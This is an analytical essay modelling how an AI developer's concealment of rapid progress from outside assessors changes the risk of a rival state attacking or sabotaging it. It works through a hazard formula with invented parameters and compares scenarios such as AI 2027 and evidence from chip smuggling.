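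The most useful answer is for a developer to start early. It can let assessors in, agree on measurements and help set up government channels while its progress is ordinary and each report is reassuring. Patell and Guest think commitments might need to hold only until the strategic situation changes. A rival is also more likely to trust a reporting system that has been accurate for years than one whose first report is alarming. But the developer then has to keep reporting when its experiments speed up. If it turns the assessors away at that point, the rival will probably guess why.

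## How does concealment change the hazard over time?

A developer that excludes outside assessors replaces a fairly steady risk with one that jumps when a rival finds out what the developer was hiding. A small model illustrates which quantities matter here, but all its numbers are invented, so it is not a forecast.

### A secret that can come out

Suppose two companies have both cut their experiments from a month to three days. One announces it and faces an attack hazard of *a* per year, where an attack is any preventive action. The other says nothing, so its rival can only suspect, and while the secret lasts the hazard is *s*, normally lower than *a*. The rival discovers the secret at a rate of *d* per year, so a *d* of 0.5 means secrets last two years on average. After discovery the hazard becomes *b*, which may be higher than *a* because the rival may take the concealment as a sign of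 hostile intent.

The hidden company can get through *T* years without an attack in two ways. The secret may last the whole time without provoking an attack on suspicion, which has a probability of exp(−(*s*+*d*)*T*). Or the rival may discover the secret at some point and still not attack in the time that remains. Adding up that possibility over every date of discovery gives the rest of the formula for the chance of no attack:

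exp(−(*s*+*d*)*T*) + *d*[exp(−*bT*) − exp(−(*s*+*d*)*T*)] / (*s*+*d*−*b*)

If *T* is two years and *a* is 0.04, the constant-hazard formula gives the open company a 7.7 percent chance of an attack. The table shows the hidden company's chances, with small differences due to rounding.

| Hidden company | *s* | *d* | *b* | Rival finds out | Attack on suspicion | Attack after discovery | Any attack |
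|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept secret | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 18% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Middling secret | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 63% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Leaky secret | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 86% | 0.9% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Middling secret, more suspicion | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 62% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Middling secret, no penalty for hiding | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 63% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

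A well-kept secret more than halves the risk, because the company spends most of the two years at the low hazard of 0.01. As *d* rises, the company spends more time at the hazard of 0.10, and by *d* = 0.5 its risk is slightly higher than if it had been open. With these values of *s* and *b*, concealment stops reducing the risk when *d* reaches about 0.46, where the rival has about a 60 percent chance of finding out within the two years.

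Tripling *s* adds 2.4 percentage points to the hidden company's total risk, nearly all from attacks on suspicion. Removing the penalty for hiding lowers the risk by 4 points and makes concealment the safer choice again. If neither *s* nor *b* is higher than *a*, the hidden company never faces a higher hazard than the open one, so hiding can't raise its total risk. Hiding can therefore raise the risk only if the rival punishes concealment or fears a silent company more than an open one.

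### When the danger comes

The two-year totals don't show how the timing of the risk differs between the companies. With the middling secret, the hidden company has a 2.8 percent chance of an attack in the first year and 5.2 percent in the second, while the open company has 3.9 and 3.8 percent. An executive who reviewed the decision after a year would probably conclude that secrecy was working.

An outsider who does not know whether the rival has found out would average over both possibilities and put the hidden company's hazard at 0.01 at the start. That estimate passes the open company's 0.04 after about ten months and reaches 0.065 by the end of the second year, because the rival is increasingly likely to have found out.

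Later attacks may also do more harm. The company's AI will be more capable by then, more of the economy may depend on it, and a government that thinks it is about to lose its independence may accept a greater risk of escalation. If an attack in the second year does three times as much harm as one in the first, and *d* is 0.4, hiding lowers the chance of an attack from 7.7 to 7.1 percent but raises the expected harm by about 8 percent. However, a rival might not attack if it is too late to stop anything.

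The model treats the hazard after discovery as constant, but governments usually face a crisis when they learn of a threat and then either act or get used to it. Suppose *b* is 0.4 for three months after discovery and zero afterwards. The chance of an attack on the middling secret falls from 8.1 to 7.0 percent, because a company that survives the crisis is safe. But more than four-fifths of that risk comes within three months of discovery. A forecaster who spread it evenly over two years would understate the danger after a major leak and overstate it at most other times.

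The choice of two years also matters, because the formula leaves out any risk after *T*, as if the company were then safe. Concealment looks best to someone who expects the dangerous period to be short. With the middling secret, the hidden company has a lower total risk than the open one for about the first 22 months and a higher total risk after that. Over five years, its chance of an attack is 28 percent, compared with 18 percent for the open company.

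### Does faster progress help the hider?

Suppose AI research goes twice as fast, so that two years of progress takes one. The rival then faces the same shift in power in half the time, so suppose that *a*, *s* and *b* all double. The open company's total risk stays at 7.7 percent, because it faces twice the hazard for half as long. The hidden company's risk falls from 8.1 to 5.5 percent, because the rival's spies and satellites work no faster than before (*d* is still 0.5 per calendar year) and have one year to find the secret instead of two.

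But the rival also discovers a larger gap, and it may think it has only weeks left to act. If this quadruples *b* instead of doubling it, the hidden company's risk rises to 9.0 percent. With these numbers, speed is no longer an advantage for the hider once *b* has slightly more than tripled.

A very short takeoff (the rise from automated research to superintelligence) could leave no time for an attack. If it lasts six months and a rival needs three months to prepare, only a discovery in the first three months leaves time to attack before the takeoff ends. With *d* at 0.5, the chance of that discovery is about 12 percent. But IAPS thinks a sudden jump in capability would be surprising, given how steady progress has been, and a developer that counted on one could end up having to keep its secret for two years.

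### How published scenarios treat secrecy

Most quantitative takeoff models, including the forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues, leave all this out. Narrative scenarios cover more of it. The best known is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo and colleagues about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. Only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know Agent-2's full capabilities, but several of them are spying for China, so Beijing knows almost from the start. The American public, by contrast, first hears of a later system, Agent-4, in October, when a whistleblower's memo reaches the *New York Times*. In the model's terms, *d* is very high for the foreign rival and much lower for everyone else. *What happens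 when superhuman AIs compete for control* also describes Chinese spies reporting on Agent-2 before a theft, but it uses the same fictional companies, so it hardly counts as independent support.

In *AI 2027*, discovery does not lead China to attack OpenBrain. China steals Agent-2 in February, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The cyberattacks do little immediate damage, because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections, but both countries move forces around Taiwan. The sabotage is therefore aimed at the follower, in response to a theft. The small model counts only attacks on the developer that hides, so a forecaster would need to add a hazard for attacks on the other side's project.

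By August in the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI speeds up research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain's. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, whose factories still make most American AI chips, and the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. The October leak leads to congressional subpoenas and an international demand for a pause, which China joins. If this is realistic, the developer's own legislators and allies would impose part of the penalty for concealment by forcing it to slow down.

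*AI 2027* also treats sabotage as both a possible shock and a continuing source of delay. In the version where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them cut DeepCent's pace by about 25 percent, and later by 40 percent. A year's work takes about 16 months at first and 20 months later. DeepCent loses some of that time repeatedly checking its data for tampering, so the threat of sabotage can slow a developer even when no attack succeeds.

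In that version, China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. In the other, OpenBrain races ahead, and the two countries build up huge arsenals but never fight. A forecaster can't estimate the hazard from either outcome, because a scenario follows only one path, and most paths would not include a war even if the chance of one were 20 percent.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts a much greater danger. In this model, if AI research is highly visible or its course is highly predictable, the states that are behind will eventually see that waiting means total defeat. They are then likely to strike, starting a highly destructive war. That implies a high *a* and seems to favour concealment. But if progress is predictable, a rival can work out what is coming without seeing it, so *s* would be high too and silence would give little protection.

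The two works differ on what a well-informed rival would do. In *AI 2027*, China has excellent information until the White House catches its last spy in August, and it responds with theft, treaty offers and threats. In the geopolitical model, a state in that position would strike. Part of the difference may be that stealing OpenBrain's AI model keeps China only a few months behind, so it does not see early on that it is bound to lose.

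A third treatment concerns secrets kept from a treaty partner. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends the US-Chinese deal mentioned earlier with the estimate of diverted chips. The deal would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to *AI 2040*, a secret project using the 1.5 percent of existing chips that inspectors could not trace would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Even if *d* were only 0.23 per year, nine out of ten such projects would be discovered within ten years.

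The project estimates that a covert effort in this scenario has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader who quotes this estimate in a comment on the project's blog objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the deal and cheat even if it did not expect its secret effort to win.

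The decade depends on when the agreement begins. A team member writes in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has automated coding. A hidden project would then begin closer to its goal and have to stay hidden for less time. Team members had differing intuitions about covert projects, and the team remains substantially uncertain about its estimates.

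### Which numbers could anyone estimate?

Chip smuggling provides some evidence about *d*, at least for hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, which is a little under half of the central estimate and about a fifth of the upper one. Intelligence agencies may have found more than these public sources did.

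That figure cannot be used directly as *d* in the formula, because it measures how many chips had been discovered by a certain date, not how quickly each shipment was discovered. It also does not cover capability. A careful forecaster would use separate rates for discovering a project's existence, its capability and its pace, and would set the rate for pace much higher for a rival with spies inside the company.

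The evidence on *a* is thinner. Bas and Coe's figure of about 6 percent for nearly finished nuclear programmes concerns targets that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. For AI, TIME reports that *America's Superintelligence Project* learned of an attack on one component of an American AI data centre that would have put the site out of action for months if it had succeeded. The account names neither the attacker nor the component, and one known attempt is not enough to estimate a rate when nobody knows how many others have stayed secret.

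It is also unclear what an attack could achieve. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues that nobody knows how hard it is to sabotage AI development, and that a state's willingness to strike depends on its ability to do so. *a* and *b* might both be high if one drone could stop a project, but both would be close to zero if only an invasion could. Engineers and military planners could narrow this range in peacetime by studying how long a developer would take to replace its chips, power supply or model files.

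The penalty for hiding is the gap between *b* and *a*. Measuring it would require comparing similar gains, some announced and some hidden until a rival found them, but no such set of cases exists. Past attacks on nuclear facilities are consistent with almost any value of *b*. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor within months of confirming what it was, which suggests a hazard above 1 per year. The attack on Fordow came nearly 16 years after the site was exposed, which suggests about 0.06 per year. Neither Syria nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these figures are probably too high for a strike on the United States or China, though they may be too low for sabotage.

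Nobody can estimate *s* yet. Estimating it would require knowing how a government acts on a suspicion it may never state publicly, about a project that may not exist. *s* is also likely to change over time, since suspicion can grow with silence, as in Bas and Coe's model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists among its open research questions how large the risk from secret projects is and how much countries already slow each other down with cyberattacks.

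The parameters also affect each other. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a chance to steal makes force less attractive, tighter security would lower *d* but raise *b*. A company that moved from *d* = 0.5 to *d* = 0.25 would cut its two-year risk from 8.1 to 5.5 percent if nothing else changed. If the same measures also doubled *b* to 0.20, its risk would instead rise to 9.0 percent.

### Using the model in a takeoff forecast

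Since the parameters are so uncertain, a forecaster should run several sets instead of looking for the right one. These four sets cover a wide range.

| Assumptions | *a* | *s* | *d* | *b* | Open, 1 year | Hidden, 1 year | Open, 2 years | Hidden, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals hardly ever attack | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Secrets last | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 3.5% |
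| Rivals don't punish hiding | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Secrets leak and alarm rivals | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 21.8% |

If the forecaster gave all four sets equal weight, the average two-year risk would be 6.0 percent for the open company and 7.6 percent for the hidden one. But hiding greatly reduces the risk in two of the sets and makes almost no difference in a third. The hidden company's average is higher only because hiding raises the risk so much in the fourth. Publishing the average alone would leave out this disagreement, which readers most need to see.

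To combine this with a takeoff model, the forecaster would first use the model to simulate many histories of different lengths. In each history, the computer would draw a set of assumptions, then a date of discovery, and then a date for any attack. If the attack came before the takeoff finished, the history would count as disrupted. The hazards could rise as the AI improved, and discovery could set off a short crisis.

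Lifland puts the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding at 43 percent. As a rough estimate, if every attack ended the takeoff, the last row's assumptions would lower that chance for a hidden project to between 28 and 43 percent, depending on how early in the three years the successful takeoffs finish. Under the first row's assumptions, it would stay at 42 percent or more.

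Most attacks would probably not end a takeoff, though. A corrupted training run might set a developer back a few weeks, and steady sabotage might slow it by a quarter, as in *AI 2027*. A forecaster could therefore treat these as delays and assume that only a war or the destruction of major data centres would stop the takeoff. Even a successful strike on the invented company would leave its competitors running, and one only three weeks behind might complete the takeoff unless the attacker hit it too.
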